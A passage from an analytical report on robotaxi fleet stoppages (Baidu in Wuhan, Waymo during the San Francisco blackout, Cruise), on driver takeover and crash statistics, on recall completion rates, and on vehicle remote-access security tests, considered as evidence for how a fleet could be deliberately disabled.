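Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than had a driving software failure. The 100-day article states as fact that the lost connection triggered a safety routine that stopped the cars where they were. Lu's account fits this explanation, because his car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, which a car with broken driving software probably could not have done.

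A Wuhan transport official said in April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation, but they have not yet done so. By September, according to FintecDaily, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

Something similar had happened to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, in San Francisco. Wired reported in July 2022 that nearly 60 Cruise cars had stopped over a 90-minute period one night that June after losing contact with a company server. Some blocked crosswalks and junctions. In an outage that May, Cruise lost contact with its whole fleet for about 20 minutes. Its staff could not see where the cars were, guide them to the kerb or talk to passengers.

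German law requires a driverless car to stop safely when it loses its connection. But if a server fault makes every car stop in its lane at once, the effect is the same as an order to disable the whole fleet, except that nobody decided to do so or prepared for the result. The remote staff who could otherwise move the cars cannot reach them, because they depend on the same connection.

China has since addressed this weakness. According to the 100-day article, the draft mandatory safety standard that officials completed in June required a driving system to find a reasonable response on its own if communications become unstable or remote assistance fails. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the final standard, which is not yet in force, covers Level 4 systems as well as Level 3. The draft does not specify what counts as reasonable.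 A stop in the lane might qualify on a quiet street but would be hard to defend on an elevated ring road.

### China halts new permits and then resumes them

In April China stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start pilot projects or expand into more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Local governments also had to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The halt therefore affected Baidu's competitors too, although they could keep running their existing cars.

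Some cities began issuing robotaxi permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The company Momenta received one of the first, for tests in Shenzhen. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, noted in July that the new permits covered only testing and that each city still had to make its own safety assessment. By October, the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, a final step before full commercial service, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

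Baidu's own return to Wuhan has been slower. It suspended its service there on 1 April, and residents saw its cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. In August people could book rides in three outlying districts, away from the crowded centre. This scope restriction is sensible because a stopped car does less harm on a quiet road. However, if a lost connection caused the outage, the restriction does not prevent another one. Preventing one would require a change to the servers or to how the cars respond to a lost connection, and the public cannot check whether Baidu has made such a change.

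### San Francisco: waiting at dark signals

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and waits at the junction for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

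Waymo (2026) later gave state regulators a timeline. Some signals had failed by noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

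Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Many cars stopped more than once, so some accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. The car drove on by itself after over 96 percent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

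Waymo's figure of 1,593 stops overstates the signal problem because it includes some stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in ordinary traffic. Its figure of 7,000 crossings may make the cars' performance look better than it was, since a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then drove on could still count as having crossed it.

The harm to emergency services is clearer. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). The cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road.

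### Waymo's account and its critics

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

Waymo's evidence mostly supports him. The cars were following their instructions, and the company took almost an hour to suspend service after requests surged. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, said problems began almost immediately after the power went out. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that complaints to the city about Waymo cars blocking traffic started at 4:30 p.m., half an hour before the surge in Waymo's timeline, and continued until after 10 p.m.

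The design of the software also contributed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was much smaller, and admitted afterwards that they no longer suited its scale. A rule that creates a handful of requests in a small fleet can create hundreds in a large one, even if each car behaves the same. In Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance.

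Waymo did not withdraw its cars sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. If Waymo had sent every car straight to the depot, an earlier suspension would have helped less than Koopman's criticism suggests, because the cars would have encountered more dark signals on the way and sent more queries. Parking the cars nearby, as Waymo did with part of the fleet, avoids this problem.

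Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts initially suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Waymo later blamed the volume of requests in a filing that does not mention lost connections. The company made such questions harder to settle by at first refusing to tell regulators how many cars had stopped, which it called a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number of stops three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March it still would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

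The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert. It has also given its hotline staff more training and says it can bring in more people during a crisis, though it gave no numbers at the hearing.

### How remote assistance falls behind

A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. If *k* assistants each need *s* minutes per request, together they can answer *k*/*s* requests a minute. When requests arrive at a higher rate *r*, the backlog after *t* minutes is

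*B* = (*r* − *k*/*s*) × *t*.

Suppose that 70 assistants, about the number Waymo has on duty, each need half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 145 requests arrive each minute, less than 4 percent above capacity, 275 cars will be waiting after 55 minutes, and a new request will wait about two minutes for an answer. If the request rate then falls to 130 a minute, the assistants will still need almost half an hour to clear the backlog. The half-minute and the request rates are invented, because Waymo has not published its own figures.

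One stopped robotaxi can also delay others. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that a poor system for sorting requests could lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. If car A is blocking car B, for example, an assistant who answers B first can't get it moving. The system needs to treat the cars as a group and free the one at the front first.

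Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also think companies should have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Tying conditions to fleet size is reasonable, because a company with 50 cars can fetch them all in an evening, while one with 3,000 cannot. But extra staff would be idle on most days and could do nothing if the connection failed. Reducing the number of requests to remote assistants is usually better. In the example, halving the requests would relieve the assistants as much as doubling the number of assistants.

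Emergency workers need a separate line with its own staff, because the same surge delayed answers to the hotline in San Francisco. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) explains. However, the city's fire department told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car, so firefighters have to move it themselves.

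### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

The worst injury in this group of events came from a car that moved again after stopping. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

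The car moved because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a minor side impact, leaving the traffic lane is normally a good idea. The manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, but that depended on the software correctly identifying what had just happened. The software did not recognise that a person was trapped under the car, so it treated the kerb as safer than staying in place.

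A human driver who felt such an impact would probably have got out to look. After any collision that may involve a person, a driverless car should stay still until someone has checked the cameras or the scene. This adds some risk from traffic behind, but hazard lights and emergency crews can reduce it, while moving a car over a person can kill them. The case is a good argument for the draft UN rule that a car should remain stationary after a collision.

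California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The department considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. The accusation was based partly on officials' account that the video they first saw ended before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full recording. On 26 October, it stopped driverless operations nationwide.

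In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A realistic amount of test driving would be unlikely to reveal a fault that rare, so engineers would have to find it by analysing what the car does when its software misinterprets a collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

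Driverless cars had already caused trouble in San Francisco just by standing still. According to SFMTA, the city's transport agency, state regulators had evidence by August 2023 that driverless cars had impeded emergency workers more than 50 times. The agency opposed the regulators' decision to expand the service, so it had reason to stress these incidents.

### Comparing the events

The table sets the events side by side.

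| Event | Trigger | Where the cars stopped | Number of cars | Human help | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, June 2022 | Lost contact with a server | Streets, junctions and crosswalks | Nearly 60 | Limited by the lost connection | Stoppages spread over about 90 minutes |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Misread collision | In the road, then again after dragging the pedestrian | 1 | Emergency crews | Not comparable |
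| Waymo, December 2025 | Too many requests during a blackout | Junctions and traffic lanes | Some of the 829 in the area | Remote assistants, road crews and emergency workers | Complaints over more than five hours |
| Baidu, March 2026 | Unpublished, probably a lost connection | Traffic lanes, some on elevated roads | At least 100 | Help lines that some passengers could not reach, and police | Nearly two hours for some passengers |

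The number of cars that stop is a poor measure of the harm. Waymo probably had more cars stop than Baidu, but they stopped at city junctions, where traffic was slow, and most could soon drive on. Some of Baidu's cars in Wuhan stopped on fast roads, and other vehicles hit them. Even one car can do great harm if it blocks an ambulance or stops over a pedestrian.

The times are even harder to compare. Gridlock from the blackout slowed everyone in San Francisco, including Waymo's recovery crews, so the same number of stopped cars would probably clear faster on an ordinary evening. The Wuhan figure comes from individual passengers, and some cars may have remained longer. The published cases also probably exaggerate how much disruption a typical withdrawal causes, because these events attracted attention by going badly, while a company that brings its cars in before a storm gets no press coverage.

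### What a deliberate shutdown would need

Waymo's suspension of service is the closest of these events to an intended withdrawal. The company said that most active trips ended before the cars parked or returned to the depot, which was possible because the cars could still drive. Waymo retrieved only 62 cars with its own crews or tow trucks, and emergency workers moved two. If Waymo had shut down the driving software of all 829 cars in the area, crews might have had to fetch up to 13 times as many.

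This supports withdrawing the driving software gradually, switching it off only after each car has parked. But a company would normally order a safety shutdown because it no longer trusted that software. In Wuhan and San Francisco the software could apparently still drive, so neither event shows how well a fleet with faulty perception could park itself. Such a fleet would need a simpler fallback system to drive the last few hundred metres and park.

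A disable command must also work if the connection fails halfway. Each car should receive the whole instruction at once and be able to complete it alone, so that it does not freeze waiting for the next step. The company must also decide how long a car may keep driving after losing contact. If Cruise's cars had been allowed to drive for 30 minutes without a connection, the 20-minute outage in May 2022 would not by itself have required any of them to stop. But nobody could remotely stop a dangerous car during those 30 minutes. A shorter limit, after which the car takes no new passengers and heads for the nearest safe kerb, would be a reasonable compromise.

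Companies could send the command to a few cars first, as in a staged software update. If ten cars park correctly, the company can extend the order to the next hundred. If they stop in the road, it has ten cars to rescue instead of a thousand. This might take only minutes, a worthwhile delay unless the fault is so dangerous that every minute of driving matters. The company can also send out recovery crews before it gives the order, which Baidu and Waymo could not do because their stoppages were unexpected.

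Passengers need to know what is happening before the car stops. In Wuhan the doors worked, but people on busy roads had nowhere safe to go. Parking beside a pavement solves most of this problem, and a clear message with a realistic waiting time would also help. One screen in Wuhan told passengers that staff would arrive in five minutes. Such a message is harmful if nobody comes, because passengers may stay in a lane of moving traffic longer than they otherwise would.

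Finally, any car that has just been in a collision should be exempt from the command to pull over until a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it. In a large fleet, one or two cars may well have just been in a collision when the command goes out, and without this exception they could repeat what happened in October 2023.

Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. A drill could include a deliberate shutdown, with the radio link cut partway through and a dummy lying under one of the cars.

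## Experiments and statistics on switching a function off

The rule for disabling a function compares the harm while it is on with the harm while it is off plus any harm caused by switching it off. Experiments with drivers provide evidence about the effects of switching it off, crash statistics about the protection drivers lose, and recall records about how many cars a remedy reaches. There is strong evidence about the protection automatic braking provides, but surprisingly little about the harm caused by switching a function off.

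### How long drivers take to resume control

In most experiments, volunteers sit in a driving simulator while the car drives itself, and then have to take over. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers faced 18 scenarios that varied the visibility, the gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration. They took 3.12 seconds on average to react (standard deviation 0.62 seconds), during which a car travelling at 108 km/h covers 94 metres. None of the three conditions significantly changed the reaction time, but the gap and the other car's acceleration affected how long drivers needed to get the car under control.

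Takeover times vary more outside the laboratory. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, cites 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. If some of those drivers were trained testers waiting for the system to fail, their times are a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary owner would take over. The review also found that older drivers typically need longer than younger ones under the same conditions.

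A driver who reacts quickly may not react safely. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which visual load, mental load and the driver's understanding of the situation affected how well the driver took over. Someone who looks up from a phone can grab the wheel within a second without knowing that a lorry is alongside. Researchers therefore measure steering, braking, sideways acceleration and the time left before a collision, as well as reaction time.

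The length of the warning matters at least as much as how quickly the driver reacts. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that their steering could not handle. One car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Earlier research put the average reaction time at about 2.7 seconds, so a driver who relied on the warning would respond about two seconds after the car had left its lane.

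Simulated cars with more automation give people far longer to respond. *Highly automated driving*, an experiment on how attention affects takeovers, gave drivers eight seconds. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a study of people woken from sleep, the car raised the reclined seat, announced that automation would end in 30 seconds, and stopped when the time was up. A manufacturer could use the same sequence when remotely disabling a function that can still steer. The two real cars warned so late because they had already reached the limit of what they could do.

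### When nothing warns the driver

A function can also stop steering without alerting the driver. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* examined how people detect and correct such failures, with and without an extra mental task. It graded each failure by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing.

How long a driver has to react when steering assistance stops depends heavily on the road. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide when the assistance stops. On a straight road, a sideways drift of 0.3 metres per second would bring the middle of the car to the lane line in six seconds. In a bend with a radius of 750 metres, a car that continued straight ahead would reach it in about 1.7 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel may hardly notice the change, but one who has come to rely on the function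 may not react in time.

The experimenters needed to repeat each failure to measure how much responses vary, but people who meet the same failure repeatedly become good at handling it. The same problem affects the takeover experiments. Participants in *Highly automated driving* practised switching the automation on and off twice before the main drive, while an owner may go months without an unexpected shutdown.

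Recordings of ordinary driving avoid this problem, but drivers of Level 2 cars often take over on their own initiative, so there is no request from which to time their response. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* instead measures how long before the logged disengagement the driver first acted. This is sensible, but many of these drivers chose when to take over, which a driver cannot do when the function is switched off.

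### Why small experiments cannot price a shutdown

For a maker with thousands of cars, the slowest reaction times matter more than the average, because the drivers who react slowest are the most likely to crash. If reaction times followed a bell curve with the mean and spread of the 30-driver study, about 2.3 percent of drivers would need more than 4.4 seconds, or about 114 drivers in 5,000. The real number would probably be higher, since a few people react very late.

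Applying the decision rule requires an estimate of the chance that a driver crashes during the switch. In the earlier lane-keeping example, disabling the function in 5,000 moving cars is better than leaving it on only if fewer than about one driver in 2,500 crashes. An experiment would need roughly 7,500 takeovers without a crash to show this with 95 percent confidence. If 30 drivers each completed 18 scenarios without a crash, the 540 takeovers would rule out only risks above about one in 180. Repeated takeovers by the same people also provide less information than the same number by different people.

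Simulators are still useful for comparing designs, such as a spoken warning and a light, but they cannot reproduce the fear of a real crash or the boredom of a commute that has gone smoothly 200 times. These experiments also do not cover the safer method of disabling a function while the car is parked. The danger with that method is that the driver sets off the next morning without realising that lane-keeping is off, and nobody can observe this in a session where the experimenter has just explained the controls.

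### What drivers lose without automatic braking

The best evidence on driver assistance comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which American regulators and carmakers pool data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

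Nobody knows how far each of these vehicles drove, so the analysts compared crash types. They counted crashes that a function should prevent, *R*, and control crashes that it should not affect, *C*. In its simplest form, the estimate is

effectiveness = 1 − (*R*₁/*C*₁) / (*R*₀/*C*₀),

where 1 marks vehicles with the function and 0 vehicles without it. If equipped vehicles have 50 relevant crashes for every 100 control crashes, and unequipped ones have 100, the function is 50 percent effective. The full analysis also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

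| Function | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury | Reduction, fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
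| Warning and lane-keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% | Not significant |
| Warning, lane-keeping and lane-centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% | About 12% |

A maker can use these figures to estimate the effect of disabling a function. For every 1,000 crashes in which cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead, the same cars without it would have about 1,965. Without lane-centring and its companion functions, 1,000 road departures would become about 1,046. A fault must therefore be much more serious to justify disabling emergency braking than to justify disabling lane-keeping. The braking estimate also supports the assumption that automatic braking prevents half of these rear-end crashes, which was used in the calculation about Tesla's 2021 false-braking recall, although Tesla is not a member of PARTS.

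The lane figures are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. PARTS knew which functions each vehicle had when it left the factory, but not whether they were on when it crashed. If owners used lane-centring for a quarter of their driving, and crashes were otherwise spread evenly, an overall reduction of 4.4 percent would mean a reduction of about 18 percent while it was on. The study also left out sideswipes, because police reports did not show which vehicle had left its lane.

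PARTS measured how often equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead. For a maker with a braking fault, the more important gap is that the study was not designed to count crashes in which false braking causes someone to hit the equipped car from behind. It gives a good estimate of the crashes a working function prevents, but the maker still has to find out how much harm its faulty version does.

### Driverless fleets and human drivers

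The usual comparison for robotaxis is between crashes per mile with the software driving and with people driving. The most useful independent study is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

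Insurance claims support the same conclusion. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for people in the newest cars. The second comparison is fairer because it does not credit the software with the benefits of a modern car. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re collaborated on the work.

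All of these comparisons have to account for differences in how robotaxi and human crashes are reported. Until the federal reporting rules changed in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even minor incidents, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. IIHS staff therefore read the robotaxi reports and kept only the 22 percent of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo instead raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74 percent below the human rate, rather than 82 percent.

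Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no passengers to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Among the more severe driverless crashes it examined, 28 percent caused an injury overall, compared with 44 percent when the car was occupied. Scaling up Waymo's injury rate by that ratio and removing the correction for unreported human crashes would leave an advantage of about 59 percent. This calculation is rough, because occupied cars may drive on different roads and at different times, but it suggests that the advantage is real and somewhat smaller than the headline figure.

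Results for single cities need more caution. IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and outcomes, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller gap. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco, so the percentages depend heavily on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. In Austin, IIHS found 4 percent more crashes, but Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had about two crashes.

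Towing records are a common measure of crash severity, but for robotaxis they also partly measure how often cars were stranded, because operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The robotaxi was usually the stationary car that someone else hit, so if damage were the only reason for towing, the other vehicle would be expected to be towed more often.

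### A good average and a known defect

Suppose a new release makes driverless cars misread roadworks, and this adds 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, but would remain about 80 percent below its human benchmark of 3.77. A company could still truthfully say that its cars were much safer than human drivers.

But if roadworks make up 1 percent of the miles, the defect adds ten injury crashes per million miles there, well over twice the average human rate. Keeping the cars away from roadworks would prevent nearly all the extra crashes and keep almost all of the service running. The average crash rate is a strong argument against closing the service altogether if passengers would then travel with human drivers, but not against a restriction or a rollback, because either would leave the same fleet running without the defect.

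An average also mixes many software versions, and a retrained model can fail where its predecessor succeeded. Waymo's vehicles currently have about ten injury crashes every 15 million miles. If a new release doubled that rate, a standard statistical test would have roughly an 84 percent chance of detecting the change after 15 million miles. The whole fleet drives that far in about a month, but a tenth of the fleet would need most of a year. Waymo has had about three serious injuries, so the same test for those would require about 900 million miles, more than three times what the fleet has ever driven.

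The published averages also do not reflect the faults in Waymo's recent recalls. Both IIHS and Waymo compare crashes on surface streets, while two of the recalls concern closed freeway lanes. The citations for passing stopped school buses that Waymo listed in its 2025 recall involved no collisions, so a crash rate would not include them. A fleet can have few crashes and still contain a fault that needs prompt repair, so the recall filings and the crash statistics are consistent.

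Waymo accepts this limit. Its *Safety Impact* page describes the comparison as a check after deployment and the company's safety case as the basis for judging whether a release is safe enough.

### How many cars get the fix

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that, after five quarters of reporting, owners had obtained the remedy for 61 percent of the vehicles that major makers recalled between 2010 and 2022. Completion rates were higher for newer cars and for recalls with a prompt remedy. The rate was roughly 80 percent when owners heard of a remedy within 60 days, and about 50 percent when they waited more than a year.

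Over-the-air fixes reach more cars than repairs done at a dealer. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives completion rates after eight quarters. It does not mark which recalls were over the air, but the sizes of some recalls match the agency's separate over-the-air totals.

| Recalls | Share of vehicles fixed | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
| Major makers, 2010–2022 | 61% | Five quarters |
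| Oldest vehicle no more than three years old, 2018–2022 | 84% | Five quarters |
| Tesla's seven smallest recalls on the list | 69–89% | Eight quarters |
| Tesla's five largest recalls on the list | 96.5–99.7% | Eight quarters |
| Volvo's 2023 recall of 27,457 cars | 99.5% | Eight quarters |

Rivian has likewise reported a completion rate of over 99 percent for one of its remote fixes. Such rates are best compared with the 84 percent for newer vehicles, because cars that can update themselves are seldom old. Comparing Tesla's recalls with one another is a better test because the maker is the same. If its five largest recalls were the remote ones, as their high rates suggest, remote delivery raised completion by at least seven percentage points and often by more than 20. However, NHTSA warns against comparing individual recalls because parts shortages delay some remedies.

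Tesla's 2023 recall of Full Self-Driving Beta had a completion rate of 96.5 percent after two years, which implies that up to 12,700 cars still lacked the fix. Quarterly figures also don't show how quickly the other cars received it, which matters more for an urgent fault. If one fix reaches 99 percent of 100,000 cars at a steady pace over 60 days, and another reaches 95 percent in two days and then no more, the first leaves nearly eight times as many vehicle-days without protection over the 60 days. In Volvo's brake recall, about 9 percent of the cars still had the faulty software after a month, which shows that over-the-air updates are not always fast.

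According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), recalls that makers remedied at least partly over the air covered 4.4 million vehicles in 2025, down from 6.8 million in 2024. The drop came from Tesla, which accounted for 5.1 million of the 2024 total. Among other makers, the number more than doubled, from 1.7 million to 3.7 million. The 2025 total counts 413,151 Volvos twice because the company had to repeat its camera recall.

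NHTSA has yet to publish a full-year total for 2026. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026), from a website that tracks software recalls, reports that 82 percent of the vehicles in the first quarter's software recalls could get an over-the-air fix. Without a single Ford recall of trailer equipment, the share is about 52 percent. AutoSoftToday's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026) explains that the site counts a recall as over the air if the filing mentions the method. The figure therefore covers fixes that makers offered, whether or not cars installed them.

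A remedy may also take months. NHTSA's annual report lists the Jeep hybrids that lost power after an update among the recalls that had no final remedy in February 2026. Those cars therefore had to rely on the backend setting that FCA US changed in October 2025 for at least three and a half months. Makers report only completed remedies, so no public figures show how many cars such a setting reaches or how many disable a function when commanded to.

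### The missing study

No published study compares similar cars over the same period with a function left on in some, restricted in others and switched off in the rest. Recall filings describe only the choice the maker made. PARTS compares cars that have a function with cars that never had it, so the drivers in the second group never came to depend on it. A driver who loses automatic braking after five years may follow the car ahead too closely for a while, which could leave them worse off than someone who never had it.

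A carmaker could run part of this study without leaving anyone exposed to a known fault. After switching off lane-keeping and testing a fix, it has to restore the function in stages anyway. If it chose the order of the cars at random, it could compare cars that had the function back with cars still waiting, and give a third group the function on motorways only. It would have to count every mile, including those driven by hand, because a restriction may move crashes to other roads.

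Such a trial would measure the benefit of a working function. Researchers would have to estimate the harm of the faulty version from the period before the shutdown, by comparing cars that had installed the update with cars that had not yet installed it. This comparison is weaker evidence, because owners who install updates late may also drive differently.

The number of crashes a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. If automatic braking prevents 49 percent of crashes with the vehicle ahead, a trial would need about 50 such crashes in the group without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. For the 4.4 percent effect of lane-centring and the features that accompany it, each group would need about 8,000 road departures, far more than one maker could collect during a short withdrawal. That trial would have to count hard braking and unintended lane crossings instead,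 which cars can record automatically. Researchers would first need to establish how well those events predict crashes.

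## Security tests of remote access and the risk of remote immobilisation

The power to disable a product remotely is a hazard because an outsider may gain access to it, an employee may misuse it, or the company may trigger it by mistake. Security researchers have used a laptop to take control of a moving car, and a Norwegian transport operator found that a bus maker could remotely access the power controls of the buses it made. But in the best-documented stoppages of 2025 and 2026, nobody has shown that an attacker was involved. A maker therefore has to protect its customers from its own errors as well as from intruders.

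### The Jeep demonstration of 2015

In July 2015 Wired reported that two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile connection. The driver, a Wired journalist, had agreed to the test. From miles away, the researchers cut the drive power while he was on a highway, and the car slowed as a lorry approached from behind. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes.

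Three days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. Owners received the new software on a USB stick, which they could plug in themselves or take to a dealer. The mobile network had already blocked the route that the researchers used, without any action by owners. This was the quickest remedy, while the permanent fix was slow because Fiat Chrysler could not send it over the air.

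Miller and Valasek were experts who had worked on the problem for a long time and did not want to hurt anyone, so their success is weak evidence about how likely a criminal attack was. Regulators have since required carmakers to assess the risk of such attacks, for example under UN Regulation 155.

### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the test covered surveillance through the cameras and the maker's access to the controls.

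The cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send images out of the bus. But the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, which gave the maker direct access to each vehicle for updates and diagnostics. This access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates.

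Ruter inferred from this access that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not report that anyone had done so, even inside the mountain. Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they affect comfort, the interface and diagnostics, but not vehicle control.

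The two accounts conflict less than they seem to if Yutong can use the connection to read battery data but not to send commands to the power supply. Ruter's statement does not make clear whether this is the case. In a stronger test, Yutong's engineers would try to immobilise a parked bus while Ruter recorded every message.

The comparison between the makers is also weak, because Ruter tested only one bus from each, and a new bus is more likely to have remote updates than a three-year-old one, whoever made it. Ruter's main finding still matters well beyond Oslo, since Yutong has about 110,000 buses in 130 countries and regions, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. Several European governments opened investigations. The OECD's *European Governments Investigate Remote Control Risks in Chinese AI-Enabled Electric Buses* (2025) classed the matter as a hazard,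 not an incident, because there were no reports of actual harm.

Ruter found that a firewall could easily isolate the bus, because only one route connected its critical systems to the outside world. Ruter could also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reached the bus. The experts it consulted expect these measures to become harder as buses gain driver assistance and automation, because their systems will be more closely connected.

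### Vehicles that stopped without a known attacker

In late 2025 hundreds of Porsche owners in Russia reportedly could not start their cars. The dealer group Rolf blamed the factory-fitted anti-theft system, which apparently locked the engine after losing its satellite connection. Rolf had no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately.

A lost signal can be a sign of theft, since a thief may disconnect the antenna, but innocent causes are far more common. Suppose thieves disconnect the antenna in one car in 1,000 each year, while the average car loses its signal ten times a year in garages or during outages. Only about one lost signal in 10,000 then indicates a theft, so an anti-theft system that locks the engine every time will almost always lock out the owner.

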